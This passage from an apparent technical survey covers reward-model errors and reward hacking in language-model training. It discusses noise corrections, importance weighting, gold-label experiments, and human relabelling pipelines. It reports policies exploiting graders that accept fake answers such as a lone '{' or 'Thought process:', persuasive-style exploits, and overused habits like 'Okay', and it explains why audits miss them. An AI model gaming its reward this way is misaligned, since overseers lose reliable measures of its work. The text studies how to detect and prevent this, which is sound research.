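| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 / 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.22 / 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 / 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 / 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

With error-free rewards, Qwen reached 74.3% and Llama 65.7%. On programming problems, the reward model passed 53% of bad solutions, and the correction raised Qwen from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama from 8.6% to 8.7%.

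Every comparison in the table favours the correction, but the size of the gains is uncertain. With light simulated noise, the Llama run trained on corrected rewards beat the one trained on error-free rewards by five points, although corrected rewards match the true ones only on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation. They also tried the corrected reward in ordinary GRPO, without the new standard deviation. By their algebra this leaves every advantage unchanged, yet Qwen's accuracy under the first reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They take this as evidence that the method needs both parts. More likely, training runs vary by several points, in which case the full method's gain in the same test, from 76.5% to 79.1%, could also be chance.

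The method needs labels only to estimate the two error rates. For the example rates, the theorem's worst-case guarantee requires about 450 good and 450 bad responses to estimate the denominator to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence. The usual normal approximation gives about 50 of each. The GSM8K experiments used 747 of each, with an answer key instead of human reviewers. The researchers made the bad examples by changing some numbers in correct answers, so the estimated false positive rate may not apply to the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

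A more serious problem is the assumption that all bad responses are equally likely to pass. Under that assumption, reward hacking can't happen, because no kind of bad response scores better than any other and good responses always score best on average. Suppose instead that the grader passes 5% of ordinary bad responses but 90% of bad ones written in a persuasive style. If 6% of the bad responses are persuasive at the start, the overall false positive rate is still 10%. The corrected reward then averages 1.00 for a good response and 1.14 for a persuasive bad one, so the correction has widened the persuasive response's advantage from 0.10 in the raw scores to 0.14.

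Measuring the error rates again later in training would not fix this. Once half of the bad responses are persuasive, the false positive rate is 47.5%, and using the new rates would only widen the gaps between rewards without correcting their order. The team would need separate rates for persuasive and ordinary responses, so someone would have to notice the difference. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by prompt or over time to future work. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel results suggest that false positives concentrate in the kinds of responses the policy moves toward.

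### Labels from an earlier policy

All the corrections so far assume labels on the current policy's responses, but an offline human check returns labels on responses from an earlier policy. In principle, importance weighting makes these old labels usable. Each labelled response gets a weight w, equal to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. A response that has become three times as likely therefore counts three times. In expectation, the weighted average of the old labels equals the average label that people would give the current policy's responses.

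The price is that a few responses come to dominate the average. The usual measure is the effective number of labels, n / E[w²], where the average is over the old policy's responses. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that E[w²], which is one plus a quantity called the chi-squared divergence, determines how large a sample importance weighting needs. It is never smaller than the exponential of the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes. Therefore

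effective number of labels ≤ n × exp(−KL)

At a KL divergence of 1 nat, 500 labels have an effective sample size of at most 184. This limit falls to 25 at 3 nats and to about one at 6 nats. The divergence is measured over whole responses, so it adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token response, which reduces the effective sample size of 500 labels to at most about three. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions a sample of about exp(KL) is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. At 10 nats, that is about 22,000 labels.

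The effective number of labels can be far below the bound. Suppose a fault appeared in 0.1% of the old policy's responses and now appears in 30%, while the other responses keep their relative frequencies. The KL divergence is about 1.5 nats, so the bound is 116 effective labels out of 500. The actual number is between five and six, because each faulty response has a weight of 300.

A team might not notice this problem. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a version of the effective number that a team can compute from its sample's weights. In this example, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 old responses contains the fault. All the weights would then be about 0.7, so the computed value would be the full 500, even though no label covers the 30% of the policy's current responses that have the fault.

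### Refitting the reward model

Because the weights fail so quickly, pipelines usually fit a reward model to the labels and use it to score the new responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) already used this design, fitting a reward function to people's comparisons of short video clips while a policy trained on the function's current predictions. A reward model needs no probability ratios. If people rejected old answers that buried a referral in verbose text, the model can give a low score to a new answer with the same fault, even if the old policy would almost never have written that answer.

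Using a reward model trained on old responses to score new ones assumes that the features people rewarded in the old responses predict what they would think of the new ones. The old labels can't be used to test this, because they contain no examples of what has changed. If a fault appeared in no labelled response, the labels don't directly constrain how the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning favours the faults that score well.

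Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combine the two approaches. They show that the shift between old and new responses makes the fitted reward model inconsistent, so more old labels would not correct it. They refit it several times during training, giving more weight to labelled responses that resemble the current policy's. They report a more accurate reward model and a better final policy without any new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts an old reward model to the current policy's responses during training, and reports faster learning and better generalisation. Both methods make better use of existing labels, but neither adds information about a fault that people have never seen.

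### Doubly robust methods

Importance weights fail if the probabilities are wrong, and reward models fail if the predictions are wrong. Doubly robust methods, which come from causal inference, combine the two so that only one has to be right:

average prediction on the new policy's responses + average of w × (human label − prediction) on the old labelled responses

If the predictions are right, the differences in the second term average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second term cancels the predictions' average error on the new policy's responses. If both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias is roughly the product of the two errors, so weights off by 20% and predictions off by 10 points leave a bias of about 2 points.

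*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies this to training language models on texts that people had rated individually. The plain method weights the human ratings, and the doubly robust method adds a model that predicts ratings. The predictive model can be wrong without introducing bias, because the researchers assigned texts to readers at random and so knew the assignment probabilities. They tested both methods on comments labelled for hate speech and on short arguments for supporting protesters in Hong Kong, and used GPT-4 to choose the better text.

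On the hate speech data, the doubly robust method beat training on the predictive model alone. On the Hong Kong data, the plain method beat the doubly robust one, probably because the ratings were hard to predict and a poor predictive model added noise. The test most relevant to a bad grader reversed the sign of every rating used to fit the predictive model, so that the model scored the worst arguments highest. Training on that model alone did significantly worse than before, while the doubly robust method improved slightly, which Lin and colleagues could not explain. GPT-4's verdicts are a weak measure here because GPT-4 agreed with people only about as well as they agreed with one another, and that agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

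Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to preference pairs. Their method uses a preference model, which predicts which response a person would choose, and an estimate of the reference policy that wrote the labelled responses. They prove that the trained policy's shortfall depends on the product of the errors in these two components. In their bounds for the standard methods, the shortfall depends only on the reward model's error for reinforcement learning with PPO, and only on the reference policy's error for Direct Preference Optimization.

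One test of the estimator used film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences and the true value was 0.681. With enough labels, the estimate was still fairly accurate when random numbers replaced the preference model or a different model replaced the reference policy. When both were replaced, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 labelled pairs. In training runs on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, the doubly robust policy won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of Direct Preference Optimization. The advantage was smaller on dialogue. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry preference model, the method won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with Direct Preference Optimization.

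Both papers assume that the old policy could have written anything the new one writes, and Xu and colleagues also require an upper limit on the weights. In practice they cap large weights to keep training stable. In the example of the fault that grew from 0.1% to 30% of responses, a cap of 10 would make the human labels on that fault count as if it appeared in 1% of responses. For responses with the fault, the estimate would then depend almost entirely on the preference model, which reward hacking has made unreliable there. Double robustness is useful for moderate changes in the policy, but after a large change the team needs new labels.

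### Paying to see the reward

The question of when to collect those labels is older than language-model training. In 2016, Paul Christiano described semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a fraction of its attempts but must do well on all of them. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016), the agent can choose at each step to see its reward in exchange for a fixed penalty. Its goal is to maximize its total reward, seen and unseen, minus these penalties.

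They mainly study bandits, the simplest such problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options with unknown average rewards. In an ordinary bandit, the worst-case loss from not knowing the best option grows as the square root of the number of rounds n. When each observation costs money, the loss grows as n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000. It is larger because an agent trying to tell two nearly equal options apart normally gives up only the small difference between them on each trial, but here it also pays for each observation.

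Greedy rules, which value labels one at a time, collect too few of them. One more label rarely changes which option looks best, so the agent treats each as worthless and stops early. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many labels it would take to change the agent's choice, and requests labels if their total cost is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. A team planning an audit faces the same decision, and should ask whether a whole batch of labels could change its conclusion.

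Krueger and colleagues also find that the best strategy in a bandit is to observe for a while and then stop for good. If another observation isn't worthwhile now, it will be even less so later, when fewer rounds remain in which to use it. This depends on the rewards staying the same. In language-model training, the policy's outputs change and the grader's error rates change with them, so old observations become less useful and a team that stops checking gradually loses track of the grader's errors.

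In problems with several steps, the value of a label also depends on whether the agent could act on it. Labels on situations the agent can't avoid are useless, because no verdict would change its behaviour. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) addresses the planning problem by searching over possible future sequences of actions and observations. Krueger and colleagues assume that rewards arrive immediately, but point out that people can't provide immediate rewards when the agent acts much faster than people do. Their agents also get no information about an attempt's reward unless they choose to observe it, whereas a language model's automatic grader scores every response, including those the grader gets wrong.

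## Experiments in which a known answer stands in for the human

Researchers need a correct label for every response to measure how far an automatic grader drifts from the truth during training. People can't label that many responses, so researchers use a cheaper substitute: an answer key for mathematics problems, a large fixed reward model, or an LLM judge much stronger than the grader. They treat the substitute's labels as correct and call them gold labels.

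A known answer can supply the training labels that people would otherwise provide. It can also score the policy's responses throughout training without affecting the reward, so researchers can compare the automatic score with the true one at every update. El Mansouri and colleagues used an answer key this way to test their noise correction. Labels from a known answer are also cheap enough for researchers to repeat an experiment with a hundred times as many.

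### Simulated labellers and the distance a policy can travel

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a policy, a small version of GPT-2, to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. A classifier fitted to Amazon reviews stood in for the human, and the continuation with the highest classifier score was always taken as the human's choice. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the policy. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. Each run generated two million continuations, so there was one simulated human choice for every 33 to 100 continuations.

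That test kept the policy about 8 nats from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the policy moves further. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models to these labels and optimised policies against them. The large model's score, which served as the true score, rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

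They describe the curve with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the true reward is approximately

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. The formula fails very close to the starting point, but beyond that the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward is 1.4 at a divergence of 4 nats, peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats and falls to 0.8 at 100 nats. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, and larger reward models did better because their β was smaller.

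A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was the same as without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What more labels buy

In the same experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the models, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't. A few hundred audit labels would therefore have been too few to train a reward model from scratch in this setting. Refining a reward model that already works may take fewer labels.

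In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable true reward depends on the number of labels. They fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The peak true reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were strictly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Their fit shows no threshold at 2,000 comparisons.

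Their theory gives a reason for the slow growth. If response quality follows a bell curve and the comparisons are used to find the best of many responses, the expected quality of that best response rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number compared. The theory also implies that the useful KL divergence grows with log M, so a policy trained further than its labels support gains nothing and risks reward hacking.

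The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt at every size, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A team that spread 600 labels over 600 prompts might do better than the curve predicts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written rather than training policies, so no policy could develop new kinds of response that fool the grader.

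### A judge checked against the answer key throughout training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a policy and checked the grader on every response the policy wrote. The grader is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer. It receives a mathematics problem, a response and a question about whether the final answer is correct, and returns probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. These probabilities can depend on which option comes first, so the researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results.

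They then recalibrate the averaged probability p with a two-parameter curve called a Platt fit:

reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The parameters a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 were fitted to 1,024 labelled responses from four other models and stayed fixed during training. The fit mostly lowers the scores. A probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and 0.50 becomes 0.36.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 256 responses in each of 100 updates. The researchers checked all 25,600 against an answer key that did not affect the reward. The judge's AUROC was 0.956, meaning that a randomly chosen correct response scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the share of correct responses, was 0.074. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy with an ordinary judge, which used the same underlying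 model and calibration labels but took its probabilities from the model's next word. That judge had an AUROC of 0.943 and an expected calibration error of 0.141.

After training, the researchers tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
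| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge was clearly better than a random reward and about as good as the answer key. Its lead over the ordinary judge was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Halving the calibration error therefore had little visible effect on the policy.

The main reason is that the policy got all eight responses right or all eight wrong in 57% of the groups, which left GRPO no real difference to learn from. Better ranking could help only in the remaining groups. When a group contained exactly one correct response, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge 52.3%.

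If all eight responses in a group are correct and the judge scores them between 0.95 and 0.99, the differences are noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor used Dr. GRPO, which leaves these differences tiny. Ordinary GRPO would have divided them by their standard deviation and turned them into full-sized updates, which could have done harm.

The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But the run lasted only 100 updates, and the judge was about sixteen times the size of the policy. In a separate run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. Its outcome probability averaged 0.28, but only 17% of responses were correct. It still ranked responses fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The old calibration labels couldn't reveal the overconfidence, but a random audit of 100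 new responses probably would have, since an 11-point gap is about three standard errors or more. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred hard responses but haven't yet trained a policy that way.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept absurd ones. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare a response with a reference answer to a mathematics problem. Six of their seven judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct answers and their accuracy on incorrect ones) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's own answers. Some still accepted a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer was correct.

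Before training, the researchers tested each judge on 14 such patterns across 471 problems and recorded how often it accepted each one. They also sampled the starting policy to find how often it wrote each pattern. A pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates. If a pattern makes up 4% of the policy's responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, an update with 256 responses contains about six rewarded examples. If the judge accepts a pattern 90% of the time but the policy writes it in only 0.3% of responses, the same update contains fewer than one rewarded example on average.

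The base policy wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to write each one at a low rate before training it with GRPO. A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. Predictions based only on the judge's false positive rate were right in six of those 12 runs, and predictions based only on the policy's habits were right in two.

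Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit a judge. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from had a lower accuracy, 0.933, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the other. Larger judges could also make this error, and one with 35 billion parameters accepted the same symbol on 85% of problems. The policy never exploited xVerify, a small judge built for checking answers, which accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

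The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems. On these problems, the judges accepted about a fifth of the responses early in training, so an accepted fake answer scored well above its group's average and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where most responses passed, the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. An audit for reward hacking should therefore include many prompts on which the policy usually fails.

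Reviewing a random sample of the starting policy's responses would not have found these flaws. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of containing even one example. The audit worked because the researchers already had a list of suspicious patterns and wrote the bad answers themselves. People could contribute to such a list, but the method can't predict a flaw nobody has thought of. It also predicts only the first pattern to take hold. In several runs, that pattern was later replaced by another that the judge accepted more often.

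These results are limited evidence about ordinary training because they depend on the artificial fine-tuning. Without it, the policy did not exploit any judge within 300 updates. A larger policy or a longer run might find the same patterns without the fine-tuning, or find different ones.

### Repairing the grader and training again

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. The policy exploited another pattern in every run. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, exploitation began only 10 and 20 updates later than before.

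Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested a broader fix in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a policy to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The ground truth was the score on MindEval, a simulated-patient benchmark in which an LLM judge rates whole conversations from 1 to 6. The policy's MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by update 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

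A reviewer who reads one reply at a time has no reason to object to "Okay", because its overuse is visible only across many replies. People who check for reward hacking therefore need to see batches of responses side by side. Baldo and colleagues instead had a language model read 32 responses every five updates and describe habits that the reward model seemed to favour. An LLM judge then penalised every response with one of these habits. With the penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

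The researchers then tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 new preference pairs to its original 30,000 or so and refitted it. In each new pair, the rejected response showed at least one of the habits and the preferred response showed none. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the reward again rose, while the MindEval score again rose and then fell. Most of the habits the policy developed in this run were new.

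No person labelled the new pairs. The LLM judge identified which responses showed a habit, and the preferred response also had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model. The new data therefore trained the reward model to penalise the listed habits but otherwise to keep its old scoring, including errors that nobody had listed. Psychologists comparing the same responses might have rejected some of the preferred ones for faults outside the list. The experiment is good evidence against correcting a reward model with a list of its known faults, but much weaker evidence against correcting one with fresh human labels.

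Accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A team relying on this figure couldn't have told whether the repair had worked or whether the policy would exploit the new model.

One refit also can't show whether repeated refits would gradually solve the problem. Gao and colleagues made a prediction about this from their formula. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model in each, every round adds (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)). The total is

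d × (α − β log d + β log k)

so k rounds add βd log k to the true reward. In the earlier example with β = 0.4, splitting the journey to the peak into four rounds would raise the reward from 1.8 to 4.3. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and expected it to fail for very short rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again. Reward hacking became less severe from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds.

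The best results came from fitting each reward model to the labels from all rounds so far. Some of this improvement may come from having more labels rather than newer ones, since the fourth reward model had four times as many as the first. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also safer, because a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from bad behavior it had already learned.

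These results are more encouraging than those of Baldo and colleagues, possibly because Wolf and colleagues labelled new responses with the gold model, which could correct any error. Baldo and colleagues corrected only the errors on their list. However, the policy in the four-round experiment had just 410 million parameters, and a larger one might find new faults faster than four rounds of labels can correct them.

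### Sending only uncertain cases to a better judge

If correct labels are expensive, a team would want to buy them only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the expensive checker. Their reward model compares two responses and also measures how far the pair lies from its training data. When this distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1's verdict on which response is better replaces the reward model's.

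They first used two benchmarks with known answers, RewardBench and RM-Bench, and compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Benchmark | Share sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

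The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. On RewardBench, sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs gave 86% of the benefit of sending it all of them. On RM-Bench, the largest batch of uncertain pairs took 15% longer to judge than a random batch of the same size, and people would probably also need longer for such pairs.

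Uncertainty doesn't reveal every error. RM-Bench has a hard subset in which the worse response has the more attractive style, and the reward model alone got only 44.9% of it right, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on this subset to 65.3%, still well below DeepSeek-R1's own 78.9%. The remaining gap comes from pairs that the reward model got wrong with low uncertainty. Reward hacking could produce many such errors, which is another reason to keep some random checks.

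The benefit for a trained policy is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests graded by a language model, the policy trained on the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 during training raised this to 29.8%, against 28.5% for a similar number of random pairs. But sending 6.4% at random lowered it to 26.5%, even though the verdicts came from a better judge, so differences of one or two points may be chance. Another possible cause of the drop is that Xu and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1's ties as no difference but treated its preferences as near-certain, which gave the pairs with a preference more influence on the update than the others.

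DeepSeek-R1 answered before each update, so the experiment tests how to choose cases but not how to use verdicts that arrive late. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators but didn't try it. Even their strictest threshold produced 7,668 requests in one pass over about 20,000 prompts.

### Human error, disagreement and delay

Ziegler and colleagues simulated the human with a review classifier that always gave the same answer to the same question, whereas people often disagreed. When the researchers chose the best of four continuations for sentiment, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with hired labellers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier's scores also differed from human preferences. In 77% of comparisons, people preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to one trained on the classifier.

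Aouad and colleagues simulated disagreement with random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The true reward still grew slowly with the number of comparisons, though the fit was looser. Random errors are easier to handle than errors reviewers share, because random errors cancel out. If each label is wrong a third of the time, independently of the others, the majority of nine labels is right about 86% of the time. But if most reviewers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, adding more labels reinforces that error in the reward model.

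Gao and colleagues describe the use of a reward model in place of human labellers as the main limitation of their work. Human labels can differ from what people want, for instance when labellers choose an option that only appears to meet their aim, and a policy can exploit that difference. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot detect this exploitation, because they treat the model's labels as correct by definition. The gold model may also share errors with the smaller models fitted to its labels, in which case the measured gap between automatic and true reward is too small.

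Wolf and colleagues stopped training while the gold model labelled each batch, so every new reward model started with labels on the latest policy's responses. This setup did not simulate delay, which researchers could easily do by withholding the gold labels for 50 updates while the policy continues to train.

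## Experiments in which human labels correct selected model judgements

A language model can label hundreds of thousands of preference pairs at low cost, but human reviewers can check only a few thousand, so a team has to choose which ones they see. Several recent methods take the same approach. A language model labels every pair, and engineers fit a reward model to the labels. A rule then selects the labels most likely to be wrong, people correct them, and the engineers refit the reward model to the mixture of human and model labels. These steps can be repeated.

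Suppose a language model mislabels 25,000 of 100,000 pairs and people have time to check 6,000. If they checked pairs at random, they would correct about 1,500 errors. If a rule selected only mislabeled pairs, they would correct 6,000, and 19,000 errors would remain. The approach therefore also relies on the refitted reward model to extend the corrections to similar pairs that nobody checked.

### Sorting pairs by score gap

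In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built such a cycle for two widely used datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs of chatbot responses, and TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o labelled the pairs from a short description of the task and the criteria, which the researchers did not fine-tune. They then fitted a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B to these labels.

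A reward model does not reproduce every label it was trained on. For each pair, the researchers took the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o chose and subtracted its score for the one GPT-4o rejected. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, and a negative gap means the reward model scored the other response higher. Sorted from largest to smallest, the gaps form a curve that drops steeply, flattens out and then drops steeply again. The researchers call the left bend the elbow and the right bend the knee, and locate both from the curve's slope. They also mark a reflection point, where the gap is as far below zero as the elbow is above it.

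With an invented elbow at 3 and knee at 0.5, one round would treat the pairs as follows:

| Part of the curve | Score gap | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the elbow | Above 3 | Keep GPT-4o's label |
| Elbow to knee | 3 to 0.5 | Keep the label, but leave out pairs near the knee |
| Knee to reflection point | 0.5 to −3 | People label pairs, starting from −3 |
| Beyond the reflection point | Below −3 | Flip the label automatically |

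The last row's labels are probably wrong, because the reward model contradicts them as strongly as it supports those in the top row, and flipping them saves human time. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes similar rules that involve no people. One treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as mislabelled and either removes them or flips their labels.

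People label 4% of the pairs in each round. Each human label appears four times in the next training set so that GPT-4o's far more numerous labels don't outweigh it. A "back-off ratio", which sets how many doubtful pairs near the knee to leave out, starts at 60% and falls to 10% in later rounds as the labels become more accurate. The researchers ran the whole cycle on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest.

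On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs, raised accuracy on held-out preferences from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Reward models fitted to the full relabelled datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR, which Xu and colleagues describe as comparable to full human annotation. Adding the same number of human labels at random helped far less, as the ratios they report imply gains of roughly one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

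The 6% of pairs that people labelled made up about 24% of the quarter that the method worked on. GPT-4o had mislabelled about the same share of that quarter, so the human labels could have corrected most of its errors there. Much of the saving in human labelling comes from using the reward model to label the other three quarters.

In tests that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, human corrections had almost no effect unless the researchers also repeated them in the training set to give them more weight and left out pairs with doubtful model labels. Over five rounds on HH-RLHF, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy ended at 75.7% without any human labels, and at 75.8% with human labels but without the other two steps. The researchers mention neither step when describing the random baseline, so part of the advantage over random selection may come from these steps and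 not from the choice of pairs.

Collecting the human labels over several rounds beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2 points, but making the batches smaller brought no clear further benefit. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches, which suits an offline human check.

### Where the RLTHF labels came from

The researchers looked up existing labels in the datasets for these experiments instead of collecting new ones. Beforehand, they had fitted a reward model to all the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting labels served as the ground truth in all the experiments.

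The researchers flipped labels because the original ones contain many mistakes, and the mislabelled pairs fall in the same part of the curve as the pairs that the method sends to people. But the flipping also made every label agree with a single reward model, so the simulated reviewers were as consistent as the gold reward models in earlier experiments. Real reviewers would face many of the pairs on which people err most. The result is good evidence that a few corrections can reproduce a consistent standard, but it is unknown how many would be needed when reviewers disagree.

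The selection rule can also miss systematic errors in GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns the same preference, and the wrong labels get large positive gaps. This places them to the left of the elbow, where the method keeps them. When GPT-4o does correctly choose a short answer, the gap may be negative enough that the method automatically flips the correct label.

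As a safeguard, humans check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from the left end of the curve. For a quarter of HH-RLHF, that is at most 40 pairs, and a sample of that size would miss a fault affecting 1% of the pairs two times out of three. A larger random sample would be more likely to catch such faults and would give an unbiased error rate.

### Finding errors with a human-labelled set

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared the reward model with human labels to find its errors, including those it made with confidence. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and built up two sets of checked labels, a gold set labelled by people to test the reward model and a silver set labelled by language models to train it.

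Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, produced roughly 100,000 labels over about nine months, at a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week. They worked from notes that language models had written for each pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a good response should have, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators could use search engines and other language models but had to make the final judgement themselves.

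The process ran for eight rounds. In each round, the researchers fitted a reward model to the silver set and calculated the probability p that it gave to the human choice in each gold pair. They then retrieved k similar pairs from a pool of unchecked data:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

When the reward model makes a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.7, the system retrieves three pairs (8 × 0.3 = 2.4, rounded up). It retrieves four at a confidence of 0.51 and one at 0.95. When the prediction is wrong, it retrieves eight pairs regardless of confidence. Most of the new training data therefore comes from areas where the reward model is weak.

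Language models labelled the retrieved pairs. For each pair, the system found similar pairs in the gold set and added up to eight of them, with their human verdicts, to the models' prompt. Several models each judged the pair more than once, and their combined verdict went into the silver set. A single human label could therefore expose an error and then help the models judge similar pairs.

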